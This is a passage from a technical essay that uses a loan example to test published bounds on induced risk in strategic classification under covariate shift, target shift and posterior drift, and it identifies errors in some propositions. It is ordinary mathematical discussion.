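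Label noise loosens this bound, as it did in Theorem 3.1, but here the lender can remove its effect. Applicants with the same score have the same weight, so the covariance depends only on the error rate at each score, not on which of those applicants default. The lender can therefore replace r(1 − r) with the variance of that rate across scores. For a threshold of 0.5, the error rate rises linearly from 0 at the lowest score to 0.5 at the threshold, then falls linearly to 0 at the highest score. Its variance is 0.021, which reduces the bound from 0.158 to 0.053. The induced risk then lies between 0.197 and 0.303, an interval about half as wide as the one from the share of movers. The lender must also estimate the error rate at each score, but it can do so from the source data.

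### The cost of ignoring the response

Theorem 4.2 of Liu and colleagues bounds how much higher the induced risk of the source-optimal classifier, h_S, is than that of the induced-optimal classifier, h\*. Write C(h) for the covariance between the weights that h induces and the mistakes that h makes. Every classifier's induced risk is its source risk plus C(h), so the excess of h_S is

(source risk of h_S − source risk of h\*) + C(h_S) − C(h\*)

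The bracket is zero or negative, because h_S has the lowest source risk in the class. The excess is therefore at most C(h_S) − C(h\*). Liu and colleagues apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to each covariance, drop the factors 1 − r, and replace the source risk of h_S with the larger source risk of h\*. The result is:

excess induced risk of h_S ≤ √(source risk of h\*) × (SD of the weights under h_S + SD of the weights under h\*)

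In the loan example, the source risk of h\* is 0.26 and each standard deviation is √0.133 = 0.365. The bound is 0.51 × 0.73 = 0.37, and the true excess is 0.01.

Almost all of the slack comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz step. Before that step, the bound on the excess is nearly tight at 0.02, because C(h_S) is 0 and C(h\*) is −0.02. The inequality then replaces each covariance with the largest value it could take, which requires mistakes and weights to be perfectly correlated. Using the error rate at each score, as for a single classifier, lowers the bound to 0.11.

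| Budget B | True excess | Twice the share of movers | Theorem 4.2 | Theorem 4.2 with label noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.033 |
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.076 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

When the budget B shrinks to a tenth, the true excess shrinks to a hundredth, but the bound in Theorem 4.2 shrinks only to about a third because it grows with the square root of B. The bound is therefore loosest relative to the true excess when responses are small, which is when a lender would most want assurance that it can ignore them.

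Liu and colleagues interpret the sum of standard deviations as the case where the two classifiers induce adaptations in "opposite" directions. But a standard deviation has no direction, and the sum is just as large when both classifiers move people in the same direction, as both thresholds do here. The excess is large when the response to h_S adds to h_S's mistakes and the response to h\* removes some of h\*'s. Whether this happens depends on the signs of the covariances, which the bound discards.

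#### The missing factor of two

Proposition 4.7 is meant to state what Theorem 4.2 implies for the response model in the loan example. The variance of the weights is 2B/3 for both classifiers, so the sum of the standard deviations is 2√(2B/3). Substituting this gives:

excess induced risk of h_S ≤ 2 × √( (2B/3) × source risk of h\* )

Liu and colleagues omit the leading 2 from the bound in both their 2022 preprint and the 2023 conference version. In the proof, they compute the variance correctly and then say only that plugging it into the general bound gives the result, so the most likely explanation is that they dropped one of the two standard deviations. For B = 0.2, the printed bound is 0.19 instead of 0.37. The loan example also satisfies this smaller bound, which may hold for the whole model, but Theorem 4.2 does not imply it.

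They also say the proposition can be used without knowing how D(h) depends on h, since the lender can compute the source risk of h\* from the source data and an estimate of h\*. But the figure 2B/3 comes from a complete model of that dependence, and estimating h\* also requires one. A lender that has such a model can calculate the excess directly, as in the closed-form solution, and doesn't need a bound.

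### When the lower bound is positive

The general lower bound on the larger of the two risks was half the change in the share of people who would repay, minus half the change in the acceptance rate. In the loan example it came out negative. Liu and colleagues give three conditions that make it positive under covariate shift (Theorem 4.6):

- Among people who would repay, the gain at feature values that become more common is at least as large as the loss at values that become rarer. Under covariate shift, this means that the share of people who would repay does not fall.
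- The same holds among the people whom h accepts, so the acceptance rate does not fall.
- The weight has a positive covariance with the chance of repayment minus the decision, where the decision is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection.

Because the average weight is 1, the covariance in the third condition equals the rise in the share of repayers minus the rise in the acceptance rate. If neither the share of repayers nor the acceptance rate falls, the covariance is positive exactly when the lower bound is positive. Theorem 4.6 is correct, but a lender that could check its conditions could also compute the bound.

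The loan example meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because acceptances rise by 0.087 more than the share of repayers does. A different budget would not help if the only people who change are rejected applicants who cross the threshold. Each of them adds one acceptance and at most one expected repayer, so acceptances rise at least as much as the share of repayers.

Liu and colleagues paraphrase the third condition as a tendency for people who are more likely to repay to have higher weights within the accepted or rejected group. This paraphrase omits the comparison between the groups. The chance of repayment minus the decision is zero or negative for everyone accepted and zero or positive for everyone rejected. A shift of people from rejection to acceptance therefore lowers the covariance, even if the applicants most likely to repay in each group gain the most weight.

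The condition can hold when rejected applicants improve without reaching the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and everyone who scores between 0.05 and 0.15 rises by 0.3. The share of repayers goes up by 0.03, acceptances do not change, and the lower bound is 0.015. This bound does not help the lender, who already knows that the larger of the two risks is at least the source risk of 0.25.

### Feature values that the records do not contain

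Reweighting only changes how much existing records count, so it cannot account for a combination of features that nobody in the source data has. Computing the weight there would require dividing by zero. This could plausibly happen with the applicant who spends all their savings on half their debt. The lender may have seen many people without savings and many with debts of $20,000, but perhaps nobody with no savings, a $20,000 debt and an income of $6,000. Publishing the score can lead a whole group of applicants to such a combination, because they can use the score to find the cheapest trade.

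If a share u of the new population has feature values that don't appear in the old records, the weights on those records average 1 − u instead of 1. The reweighted error rate then leaves these people out, and the true induced risk can exceed it by up to u. The proof of Theorem 4.2 also fails, because it requires the weights to average 1.

Missing outcomes cause the same problem as missing features. Suppose the lender used to reject everyone scoring below 0.4, so it never learned whether they would have repaid, and it now sets the threshold at 0.5. After applicants respond, 37.5% of them score below 0.4, and the classifier could be wrong about none or all of them. Reweighting the other records shows that errors on the remaining applicants make up 17.9% of the population, so the induced risk could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.55. This interval contains the true value of 0.25, but it is wide enough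 to include 0.5, the error rate of random guessing.

The lender can narrow the interval by assuming that repayment changes smoothly with the score and extending the curve to lower scores. This is reasonable for a single score just below 0.4, but much less so for an unusual combination of a dozen features.

### Heavy weights and small effective samples

Where the records are sparse but not absent, the weights exist but can be very large, and then a handful of old borrowers determines most of the estimate. A common rule of thumb is that n weighted records are equivalent to n/(1 + Var(weight)) ordinary ones. The loss is small in the loan example, where 1,000 weighted records are equivalent to about 880 ordinary ones.

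Now suppose 1% of the old borrowers have features that half of the new applicants will adopt. Each of those borrowers' records has a weight of 50, and every other record has a weight of about 0.5. In a set of 1,000 records, ten carry half of the total weight, so the estimate is only about as precise as one from 40 equally weighted records. If one of the ten borrowers defaulted by chance, the estimated induced risk could move by five percentage points.

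The problem grows quickly with the number of features. If a dozen independent features each shift as much as the score does in the loan example, the factors 1 + Var multiply, and the effective sample size of 1,000 records falls to about 220. This calculation assumes that the lender knows the weights exactly. If the lender has to estimate them from the probability that an application is new rather than old, small errors in that probability cause large errors in the weight wherever nearly all the applications are new. An estimated probability of 0.98 gives a weight of 49, and 0.99 gives 99.

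Lenders can cap the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biases it toward the source risk. Applicants who respond to a classifier are likely to gather in a few places just above the threshold, which is where the cap would apply.

### Weights that depend on the classifier

Each classifier here needs its own set of weights, whereas in ordinary domain adaptation one set works for evaluating every classifier. If a lender deploys a threshold of 0.5 and estimates the weights from the new applications, it can use those weights to evaluate only that threshold.

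In the loan example, using the weights for one threshold to evaluate another leads to the wrong choice. With the weights for 0.5, the threshold 0.6 appears to have an error rate of 0.267, so it looks worse than 0.5, but its actual induced risk is 0.24. The mistake also occurs in the other direction. A lender that has deployed 0.6 and uses the resulting weights to evaluate 0.5 would expect an error rate of 0.238. It would switch to 0.5, and applicants' responses to the new threshold would raise the error rate to 0.25.

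Covariate shift leaves the chance of repayment at each score unchanged, so 0.5 is the best threshold under any fixed weights. Accepting everyone who is more likely than not to repay is the best rule on the old distribution and on every distribution that a threshold induces. The source-optimal classifier is therefore performatively stable in this example. A lender that started at 0.5 would stay there however often it retrained, even though 0.6 is better. The source-optimal classifier is stable whenever the class of classifiers contains the rule that is right as often as possible at every feature value. When the class lacks that rule, the best classifier depends on how people are distributed across feature values, so changing the weights can change which classifier is best.

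To compare classifiers before deploying them, the lender has to predict each one's weights. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the ability to predict how people react to h plays a very important role. The closed-form solution above makes this prediction by assuming a budget B, and a wrong value of B would give wrong weights for every threshold.

### Weight times loss is not convex

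A lender that can predict the weights of every classifier might want to search for the one with the lowest reweighted loss. Training algorithms usually rely on a *convex* loss, meaning one whose graph between any two points never rises above the straight line joining them. A downhill search on such a function can't get stuck in a dip that isn't the lowest. The 0–1 loss is not convex, so in practice algorithms replace it with a smooth convex substitute such as squared error. Liu and colleagues point out that this substitution is not enough once the loss is reweighted, because the product of a convex weight and a convex loss need not be convex.

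In a version of their example, a person would repay a loan. The classifier forecasts a chance of repayment z, the loss is (z − 1)²/2, and the weight is 2z, since a more favourable forecast attracts more people to this person's features. Both functions are convex in z, but their product, z(1 − z)², is not. It rises from 0 at z = 0 to 0.148 at z = 1/3, then falls back to 0 at z = 1. A downhill search ends at the correct forecast of 1 if it starts above 1/3, but at 0 if it starts below. A forecast of 0 is as wrong as possible, but it adds no error because nobody with these features remains. The search then lowers the lender's error rate by driving away good borrowers whom the classifier misjudges.

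Liu and colleagues prove that the product of weight and loss is convex if each is convex and the two move together. This means that, for any two classifiers and at every feature value and outcome, the classifier with the higher loss must have a weight at least as high. They find this condition intuitive when rational people try to get accepted. It fits people who would default, because a classifier that wrongly accepts them attracts more of them, but it tends to fail for people who would repay. For example, an applicant who would repay might have a score of 0.55. A threshold of 0.5 accepts this applicant, so the loss is 0, and the weight at that score is 1.75. A threshold of 0.6 rejects the applicant, so the loss is 1, and the weight is 0.25. The higher loss comes with the lower weight, so the condition fails, since it has to hold for both outcomes at every score.

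The failure matters less for estimation than for training, since a lender that wants the induced risk of one given classifier does not have to search. It also does not always make the search hard. In the loan example, the individual irregularities cancel out when averaged over the population, and the induced risk is a parabola in the threshold between B and 1 − B. Even without this, the lender could try a hundred values of a single threshold and pick the best. But for a scorecard with a dozen weights, a grid of ten values per weight would contain a trillion candidates.

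## When the share of qualified people changes

Under target shift, the lender needs only the share of applicants who would repay after deployment, whereas under covariate shift it needs a weight for every combination of features. Target shift changes the sizes of the two groups, repayers (people who would repay) and defaulters, but not the distribution of features within each group. The classifier h therefore accepts the same fraction of each group as before.

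### One unknown number

The *true positive rate* (TPR) of h is the share of repayers it accepts, and the *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of repayers it rejects, so the two add up to 1. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of defaulters it accepts. Let p be the share of repayers in the source distribution and p(h) their share after deployment. Liu and colleagues write the induced risk as an average over the two groups:

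induced risk of h = p(h) × FNR + (1 − p(h)) × FPR

This is an exact formula, not a bound. The lender can estimate FNR and FPR from its old records, which leaves p(h) as the only unknown. The formula also works for other losses, with each group's average loss in place of its error rate.

Suppose 30% of people in the source data would repay, and h accepts 80% of them and 10% of the rest. The source risk is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.13. The induced risk is a weighted average of the two error rates, 0.20 and 0.10, so it lies between them whatever p(h) is. The lender gets this interval without assuming anything about how many people respond.

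Subtracting the source risk from the formula gives:

induced risk of h − source risk of h = (p(h) − p) × (FNR − FPR)

Under target shift, the total variation distance between D_S and D(h) equals |p(h) − p|. The general bound allows the error rate to change by as much as this distance, but in the lender's example it changes by only a tenth as much. If the lender believes that the share of repayers will change by at most 0.10, the general bound puts the induced risk between 0.03 and 0.23, while the formula puts it between 0.12 and 0.14.

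If FNR and FPR are equal, the induced risk equals the source risk for every value of p(h). A lender with a continuous score can always find a threshold where the two rates are equal. Raising the threshold from the lowest score to the highest takes FNR from 0 to 1 and FPR from 1 to 0, so they must cross. Another threshold may have a lower induced risk, but at this one the lender knows the risk in advance, provided the shift is a target shift.

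The source-optimal threshold in the loan example has this property. Neither of the example's two versions is a target shift, but a third version can start from the same source population and have people's ability to repay change, with their scores changing as a result. A threshold t then rejects a share t² of repayers and accepts a share (1 − t)² of defaulters. At the source-optimal threshold, t = 0.5, both rates are 0.25, so the induced risk is 0.25 however many people become able to repay.

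### Predicting the share with replicator dynamics

To get a single estimate instead of an interval, the lender has to predict p(h). Liu and colleagues do this with *replicator dynamics*, a model from evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population. People copy those who succeed, so a strategy gains followers if its success, or *fitness*, is above average. Here the two strategies are repaying and defaulting, and the fitness of each is the share of its followers whom h classifies correctly. The new share of repayers is the old one multiplied by their fitness and divided by the average fitness:

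p(h) = p × TPR / (1 − source risk of h)

The average fitness is the share of all people whom h classifies correctly, which is 1 minus the source risk. In the case above, h correctly classifies 80% of repayers, 90% of defaulters and 87% of people overall. Repayers have below-average fitness, so their share falls to 0.3 × 0.80/0.87 = 0.276. The induced risk is 0.128, slightly below the source risk of 0.13, because h misclassifies repayers more often than defaulters and the share of repayers has shrunk.

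This measure of fitness probably doesn't describe borrowers. A repayer whom the lender wrongly rejects has a reason to be discouraged. But a defaulter whom the lender wrongly accepts has received a loan, and in the model this counts as a failure that discourages others from defaulting. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues allow for other payoffs, with a separate value for each combination of outcome and decision. Suppose that an acceptance is worth 1 to anyone and a rejection 0. Fitness is then 0.8 for repayers and 0.1 for defaulters, with an average of 0.31. The share of repayers rises to 0.3 × 0.8/0.31 = 0.774, and the induced risk is 0.177. This version is also flawed, because it assigns a loan the same value whether or not the borrower will repay it.

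In their simulations of target shift, Liu and colleagues use a different rule, in which each person's chance of being qualified at the next step depends on their present outcome and the decision they received. Suppose this chance is 0.95 for accepted repayers, 0.80 for rejected repayers, 0.20 for accepted defaulters and 0.10 for rejected defaulters. Then p(h) is 0.353 and the induced risk is 0.135.

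The share of repayers ranges from 0.28 to 0.77 across the three rules, but the induced risk ranges only from 0.128 to 0.177. A lender can therefore tolerate a poor prediction of p(h) if its classifier has similar error rates on both groups.

### The best classifier may be a useless one

With replicator dynamics, the lender can compute the induced risk of every classifier from the source data alone. The next table shows these risks for the target-shift version of the loan example, using the original measure of fitness.

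| Threshold | FNR | FPR | Source risk | Share of repayers after deployment | Induced risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.246 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.204 |
| 1 (reject everyone) | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The rule that rejects everyone has an induced risk of zero, the lowest possible. It misclassifies every repayer, so the fitness of repaying is zero and the model predicts that everyone will stop repaying. The rule then classifies the whole population correctly. Accepting everyone also has an induced risk of zero, because the model predicts that everyone will then repay. The minimum induced risk is therefore zero in any class that contains either rule, whatever the source data.

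No lender would want to reach zero error by rejecting everyone, and accepting everyone would not plausibly eliminate default. The result arises partly because the model lets a group disappear in a single step. But it also shows a problem with trying to minimize the induced risk. When people's outcomes respond to the classifier, the lender can lower its error rate by making people easier to predict, even if this leaves them worse off and the lender without any business. This problem does not arise when the lender only estimates the induced risk of a classifier it already wants to use.

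Retraining leads to the useless rule only if the lender starts with it. Under target shift, if a share p(h) of the population would repay, the best threshold is 1 − p(h). A lender that starts with a threshold of 0.8 finds that 27% of its applicants would now repay and lowers the threshold to about 0.73. If each deployment acts on the original population, further retraining lowers the threshold towards 0.5, which is performatively stable.

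### How much the source-optimal classifier loses

Theorem 5.1 of Liu and colleagues bounds the excess induced risk of the source-optimal classifier h_S over the induced-optimal classifier h\*. A short derivation gives a stronger result than theirs. Write g(h) for the FNR of h minus its FPR. The formula for the change in risk, applied to both classifiers, gives an excess of

(source risk of h_S − source risk of h\*) + (p(h_S) − p) × g(h_S) − (p(h\*) − p) × g(h\*)

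As under covariate shift, the first bracket is zero or negative. The other two terms can be rearranged as

(p(h_S) − p(h\*)) × g(h\*) + (p(h_S) − p) × (g(h_S) − g(h\*))

Since g lies between −1 and 1, the first product is at most the difference between the two induced shares. The difference g(h_S) − g(h\*) is at most the gap between the two TPRs plus the gap between the two FPRs. Hence:

excess induced risk of h_S ≤ |p(h_S) − p(h\*)| + |p(h_S) − p| × (gap in TPR + gap in FPR)

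Theorem 5.1 has the same first term but multiplies the sum of the gaps by 1 + p instead of |p(h_S) − p|. Since |p(h_S) − p| is at most 1, the theorem follows from this bound and is weaker. The published theorem still writes the induced share as ω(h), which comes from Liu and colleagues' 2022 preprint, where it is defined as the share of positive outcomes after deployment.

Suppose the lender in the table considers only thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8. The source-optimal threshold is 0.5. The thresholds 0.2 and 0.8 tie for the lowest induced risk, and we take 0.8 as h\*. The true excess is 0.25 − 0.204 = 0.046. The share of repayers is 0.50 after the lender uses threshold 0.5 and 0.27 after it uses 0.8, so the first term of both bounds is 0.227. The second term of the stronger bound is zero, because threshold 0.5 doesn't change the share of repayers. Theorem 5.1 instead adds 1.5 × (0.39 + 0.21)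 = 0.90, which brings its bound to 1.13. The excess can't be larger than 1, so the theorem is uninformative here.

Even the stronger bound is about five times the true excess. Most of the difference comes from dropping the first bracket, which is −0.09, and from replacing g(h\*), which is 0.6, with 1. A lender that can predict both induced shares can instead use the exact formula to calculate the excess.

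### A lower bound that is never negative

Theorem 5.2 applies the general lower bound on the larger of the source risk and the induced risk to target shift. That bound was half the change in the share of repayers minus half the change in the acceptance rate. The acceptance rate before deployment is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, and afterwards p(h) replaces p. The rate therefore changes by |p(h) − p| × |TPR − FPR|, which gives:

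larger of the two risks ≥ ½ × |p(h) − p| × (1 − |TPR − FPR|)

This bound cannot be negative, unlike its counterpart under covariate shift. When the share of repayers changes, the acceptance rate changes by less, unless h classifies everyone correctly or everyone incorrectly.

The bound is small for a reasonably accurate classifier. With TPR = 0.8 and FPR = 0.1, if the share of repayers falls from 0.3 to 0.276, the bound is 0.004, while the larger of the source and induced risks is the source risk, 0.13. Even if everyone became a repayer, the bound would be only 0.105, and the induced risk would be 0.20. The lender needs p(h), TPR and FPR to compute the bound, and can use the same three numbers to compute the induced risk exactly.

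### An error in Proposition 5.3

Proposition 5.3 is meant to bound the difference between the two induced shares, the first term of Theorem 5.1, under replicator dynamics. In the published version, it reads:

|p(h_S) − p(h\*)| ≤ p × (gap in source risk × gap in TPR) / (source risk of h_S × source risk of h\*)

This is false. A counterexample is p = 0.5 with a class of two classifiers, one with TPR 0.9 and FPR 0.3, the other with TPR 0.7 and FPR 0.1. Both have a source risk of 0.2, so the gap in source risk is zero, which makes the bound zero. But the induced shares are 0.5 × 0.9/0.8 = 0.5625 and 0.5 × 0.7/0.8 = 0.4375, a difference of 0.125. Both classifiers also have an induced risk of 0.1875, so either can serve as h_S and the other as h\*.

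The failure also occurs without the tie. If the second classifier has TPR 0.65 and FPR 0.06, its source risk is 0.205, slightly higher than the first classifier's, and its induced risk is 0.179, which is lower than the first's. The first classifier is then uniquely source-optimal, and the second is uniquely induced-optimal. The printed bound is 0.015, but the true difference between the shares is 0.154.

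The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Each induced share is p times a fraction, TPR/(1 − source risk), so the proof has to bound the difference between two fractions. When they are put over a common denominator, each TPR should be multiplied by the other classifier's accuracy, but the proof multiplies it by the same classifier's accuracy. This error has no effect in the example with equal risks. The proof then replaces a difference of two products with a product of two differences. In the example, 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.8 is 0.16, but (0.9 − 0.7) × (0.8 − 0.8) is 0. Liu and colleagues attribute the inequality to a lemma in a 2015 paper on crowdsourcing by Liu and Liu, but no lemma can justify it, because the example contradicts it. Their proof of Theorem 5.1 makes a similar replacement, though the derivation above shows that the theorem is true.

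The published version has a separate error in the denominator. Its statement, though not its proof, replaces each accuracy (1 − source risk) with the source risk. The 2022 preprint correctly has (1 − source risk) in both places, but it has the same faulty numerator and also gives zero in the example. An appendix to the published version also replaces accuracy with source risk in the formula for replicator dynamics, which gives an impossible result: in the case with p = 0.3, the new share of repayers would be 0.3 × 0.8/0.13, or 185% of the population.

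A sum in place of the product repairs the proposition:

|p(h_S) − p(h\*)| ≤ p × (gap in source risk + gap in TPR) / ((1 − source risk of h_S) × (1 − source risk of h\*))

The repaired bound follows from writing the correct numerator as (1 − source risk of h\*) × (TPR of h_S − TPR of h\*) + TPR of h\* × (source risk of h_S − source risk of h\*). Since 1 − source risk of h\* and TPR of h\* are both at most 1, the numerator is at most the sum of the two gaps. For the pair with equal source risks, the repaired bound is 0.156 and the true value is 0.125.

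Liu and colleagues conclude from the proposition that a decision maker can evaluate the gap between two classifiers using only source data. This is correct if replicator dynamics describes the response, but it doesn't depend on the bound, because the lender can compute p(h) for each classifier directly from its TPR and source risk. The lender needs both quantities because classifiers with the same source risk can lead to different shares of repayers.

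### Estimating the share after deployment

Once new applications arrive, the lender can estimate p(h) without modeling the response or waiting for outcomes. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe a method that uses only a classifier's predictions. One of their examples is a program that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. In its training data, 0.1% of patients had the disease, but in January it reports pneumonia in 5% of patients. If the disease looks the same on an X-ray as before, the extra positive predictions must come from a change in the share of patients who have it.

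For a lender, the calculation starts from the acceptance rate after deployment, a′, which it can observe immediately. Under target shift, a′ = p(h) × TPR + (1 − p(h)) × FPR. Solving for the share of repayers gives:

p(h) = (a′ − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the case with TPR = 0.8 and FPR = 0.1, the lender accepted 31% of applicants in the source data. If it accepts 29.3% after deployment, then p(h) = 0.193/0.7 = 0.276, and the induced risk is 0.128. Replicator dynamics predicted the same values, but here the lender calculates them from its own applications.

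With more than two labels, the same calculation uses the *confusion matrix*, a table of how often each prediction occurs with each true label. Lipton and colleagues estimate this table on source data and solve a system of linear equations for the new shares. The classifier can be biased or inaccurate, and its scores need not be reliable probabilities. Besides target shift, the method requires that every label present after deployment occurs in the source data and that the confusion matrix is invertible, which for two labels means that TPR and FPR differ.

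The estimate of p(h) is more precise when TPR and FPR are further apart. With 1,000 new applications, the acceptance rate has a standard error of about 0.014. Dividing by TPR − FPR = 0.7 gives a standard error of about 0.021 for p(h), so the lender can't be confident that the share has fallen from 0.30 to 0.276. With a weak classifier whose TPR is 0.4 and FPR is 0.3, the standard error would be about 0.15, which makes the estimate almost useless. Lipton and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the bound on the squared error of the estimated label ratios (the new share of each label divided by the old) grows with 1/σ², where σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix. If the classifier cannot distinguish two labels, σ is zero and the method fails.

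The induced risk is easier to estimate than the share of qualified people, p(h). In the same case, it changes by only a tenth as much as p(h), so the sampling error in the acceptance rate adds about 0.002 to its standard error. Sampling error in the old records has a larger effect. If the lender estimated TPR and FPR from 1,000 of these records, 300 of which belong to repayers, the standard error of the induced risk is about 0.01. The lender can also estimate p(h) with a more accurate classifier than the one it deploys, and use that estimate to evaluate the deployed one.

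### When the shift is not a target shift

Medical diagnosis suits the method because diseases cause symptoms, and patients do not normally choose their symptoms to influence the result. Target shift is a much stronger assumption in lending, where applicants choose some of their features to influence the lender. It could hold if people became more reliable borrowers for reasons unrelated to the details of the score, and their applications changed as a result. It is unlikely to hold if applicants read the published rule and change the features it weights most.

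In the original loan example, the acceptance rate rises from 0.40 to 0.50 after applicants respond to a threshold of 0.6. With TPR = 0.64 and FPR = 0.16, the method estimates that 71% of applicants would repay and that the induced risk is 0.302. Both estimates are too high. In the improvement version, 51% would repay and the induced risk is 0.240. In the gaming version, 50% would repay and the induced risk is 0.253. The uncorrected source risk of 0.26 is closer to the true induced risk in both versions than the method's estimate is.

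In this case, the lender could discover the problem from the applications alone. Under target shift, every classifier should give the same estimate of p(h), apart from sampling error. But on the same new applications, thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8 each give an estimate of 0.50, while a threshold of 0.6 gives 0.71. The applicants are clustered just above 0.6, and no change in the share of repayers could produce that pattern.

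A shift can pass this check without being a target shift. In the case with p = 0.3, suppose that defaulters who make up 10% of the population copy the applications of typical repayers without becoming able to repay. The new applications then look exactly as if the share of repayers had risen to 0.4. Every classifier gives that estimate, so the check passes, and the formula gives an induced risk of 0.14. But h accepts 80% of the imitators, all of whom will default, so its true induced risk is 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.20. As with improvement and gaming in the loan example, the lender can't distinguish imitation from a real rise in the share of repayers until the loans fall due.

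## When deployment changes the link between features and outcome

Gaming and imitation cause posterior drift. Reweighting old records and estimating performance from a single unknown share both then fail, because each relies on a link between features and outcome that the drift breaks.

### The gaming version of the loan example

For any threshold between B and 1 − B, the applicants who move rise from an average score of t − B/3 to an average of t + B/3, and the lender accepts all of them. If they have improved, the lender is wrong about a share 1 − t − B/3 of them. If they are gaming, they keep the chance of repayment that went with the old score, and the lender is wrong about 1 − t + B/3. The difference of 2B/3 applies to a share B/2 of the population, so it adds B²/3 to the induced risk:

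induced risk = t² − t + 1/2 + B/2 − Bt + B²/3

At t = 0.5 and B = 0.2, this is 0.263, compared with 0.25 under improvement. The extra term does not depend on t, so the induced-optimal threshold is 0.6 in both versions. A lender that cannot tell which version applies would misjudge its risk here but still choose the right threshold.

All of the drift occurs between t and t + B, where the newcomers mix with applicants who already scored in that range. With t = 0.5, applicants who score exactly 0.5 now repay 45% of the time, and those who score 0.55 repay 49.6% of the time instead of 55%. Retraining would therefore raise the threshold, whereas under improvement it would stay at 0.5. The lender accepts everyone in this range, so it will see the drift in their outcomes, but only once the loans fall due.

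Until then, no amount of feature data can determine the induced risk, because both versions produce the same applications. If a share g of the movers, spread evenly over the old scores, is gaming, the induced risk is 0.25 + 0.0133g, and g cannot be estimated from the applications.

The applications narrow the range if the lender assumes that each mover's chance of repayment ends up between the old score and the new one. The induced risk then lies between 0.25 and 0.263, compared with the range of 0.15 to 0.35 implied by the share of movers. The narrower interval's width equals the rise in the average score, which the lender can measure by comparing old and new applications. The interval is narrow because repayment rises only gradually with the score. In the noise-free case, where repayment instead jumps at 0.5, the gap between improvement and gaming is 0.10.

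### Causal and spurious features

To predict whether its applicants will improve or game, a lender has to know which features affect repayment and which are only associated with it. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) represents this distinction with a causal graph that has three arrows. *Causal features*, X_c, affect the outcome Y. An unobserved variable U affects both Y and the *spurious features*, X_s, which have no effect on Y but help to predict it because they carry information about U. In the paper's lending example, income is causal, education is spurious, and U is socioeconomic status.

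Both versions of the loan example fit this graph. The score is a causal feature in the improvement version and a spurious one in the gaming version. In the gaming version, U is the applicant's underlying reliability, which stays the same when the score rises.

A *causal classifier* uses only causal features, so applicants gain nothing by changing the others. If they raise their income, it affects their chance of repayment in the same way as before. The result is covariate shift, as Góis and colleagues note, crediting Horowitz and Rosenfeld. A lender that drops the spurious features therefore satisfies the assumption it needs to reweight its old records.

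This argument requires U to be unrelated to the causal features, but socioeconomic status plausibly raises income as well as education. Suppose people from wealthier families earn more and are also more likely to repay at any given income, because relatives can help them in a bad month. Applicants who reach a higher income by working overtime then join a group that has more family support on average than they do, so they will repay less often than that group has in the past. A classifier based on income alone therefore still faces posterior drift, even though income is a cause of repayment.

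### When a causal classifier makes no mistakes

Góis and colleagues prove that a causal classifier can reach an error rate of zero after people respond (Theorem 4.6). They call a value of the causal features *ambiguous* if people with that value may repay or default depending on U. The theorem requires four conditions:

- The causal features and U together determine the outcome, with no further randomness.
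- The score that decides the outcome is continuous in the causal features, and each causal feature affects it in the same direction for everyone.
- From every ambiguous value, a change of limited size leads to a value where people repay whatever their U.
- The cost of a change is its distance, and people can afford the *max-gap*, the largest distance from the ambiguous region to its upper edge.

The classifier then accepts only those whose causal features guarantee repayment. It is too strict at first, because it rejects everyone in the ambiguous region, including those who would repay. But these people can all move to the upper edge of the region, and once there they will repay. People below the region either stay where they are, in which case rejecting them is correct, or move to the upper edge and become good borrowers too. It does no harm if people can move further than this, so the lender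 only needs to know that they will move far enough.

An appendix to the paper gives an example with exact numbers, recast here as a loan decision. Income is uniform between −1 and 1 on some scale. Half of the applicants have U = 1 and the rest have U = 0. An applicant repays if income + 0.5U is at least 0, so incomes between −0.5 and 0 are ambiguous and the max-gap is 0.5. Education is uniform between −1 and 1 for applicants with U = 0, and between 0 and 2 for those with U = 1. The table gives the error rates when applicants have a budget of 0.5.

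| Rule for accepting | Error before response | Error after response |
|---|---|---|
| Income ≥ −0.138 − 0.224 × education | 7.7% | 16.2% |
| Income ≥ 0 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Income ≥ −0.5 | 12.5% | 25% |

The first rule, the best linear rule on the source distribution, accepts 87% of applicants after they respond, and nearly one in five of those defaults. Few of these errors need come from anyone faking an education, because a unit of income counts for more than a unit of education under this rule and takes the same effort to gain. The rule's income threshold is too low for educated applicants with U = 0, who raise their income enough to be accepted but not enough to repay. The second rule, the classifier from the theorem, accepts 75% of applicants, all of whom repay. Góis and colleagues calculate that applicants are on average better off under the second rule if a default harms them by at least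 about 0.43, where an acceptance is worth 0.5.

The third rule is also causal, and on the source distribution it is exactly as accurate as the second. But applicants who respond to it need only reach an income of −0.5, where half of them default. Dropping the spurious features is therefore not enough to make a classifier accurate once applicants respond to it. The lender must also set the threshold at the income above which nobody defaults, which it can find in its old records.

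The guarantee comes with lower accuracy until people respond. In the example, the lender loses 4.8 percentage points of accuracy on the source distribution, and this loss lasts for the months or years in which applicants are still learning the rule. The lender also loses accuracy if applicants can respond less than it expected. With a budget of 0.2, the second rule still has an error rate of 7.5%, while the best linear rule for that budget uses education and has an error rate of 6.3%. The causal rule becomes more accurate at a budget of 1/3, which is below the max-gap, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

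The first condition is the hardest to meet. In the original loan example, at every score between 0 and 1 some people repay and others default, so the ambiguous region covers the whole scale and the max-gap is 1, five times the applicants' budget.

### The price of dropping a feature

For outcomes that remain partly random, Góis and colleagues measure a forecast by its logarithmic loss and split this loss, after people have responded, into three parts:

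- *Transfer error* is the extra loss from using the forecast that was best on the source distribution instead of the one that is best on the distribution it induces. This is the bias that the shift introduces.
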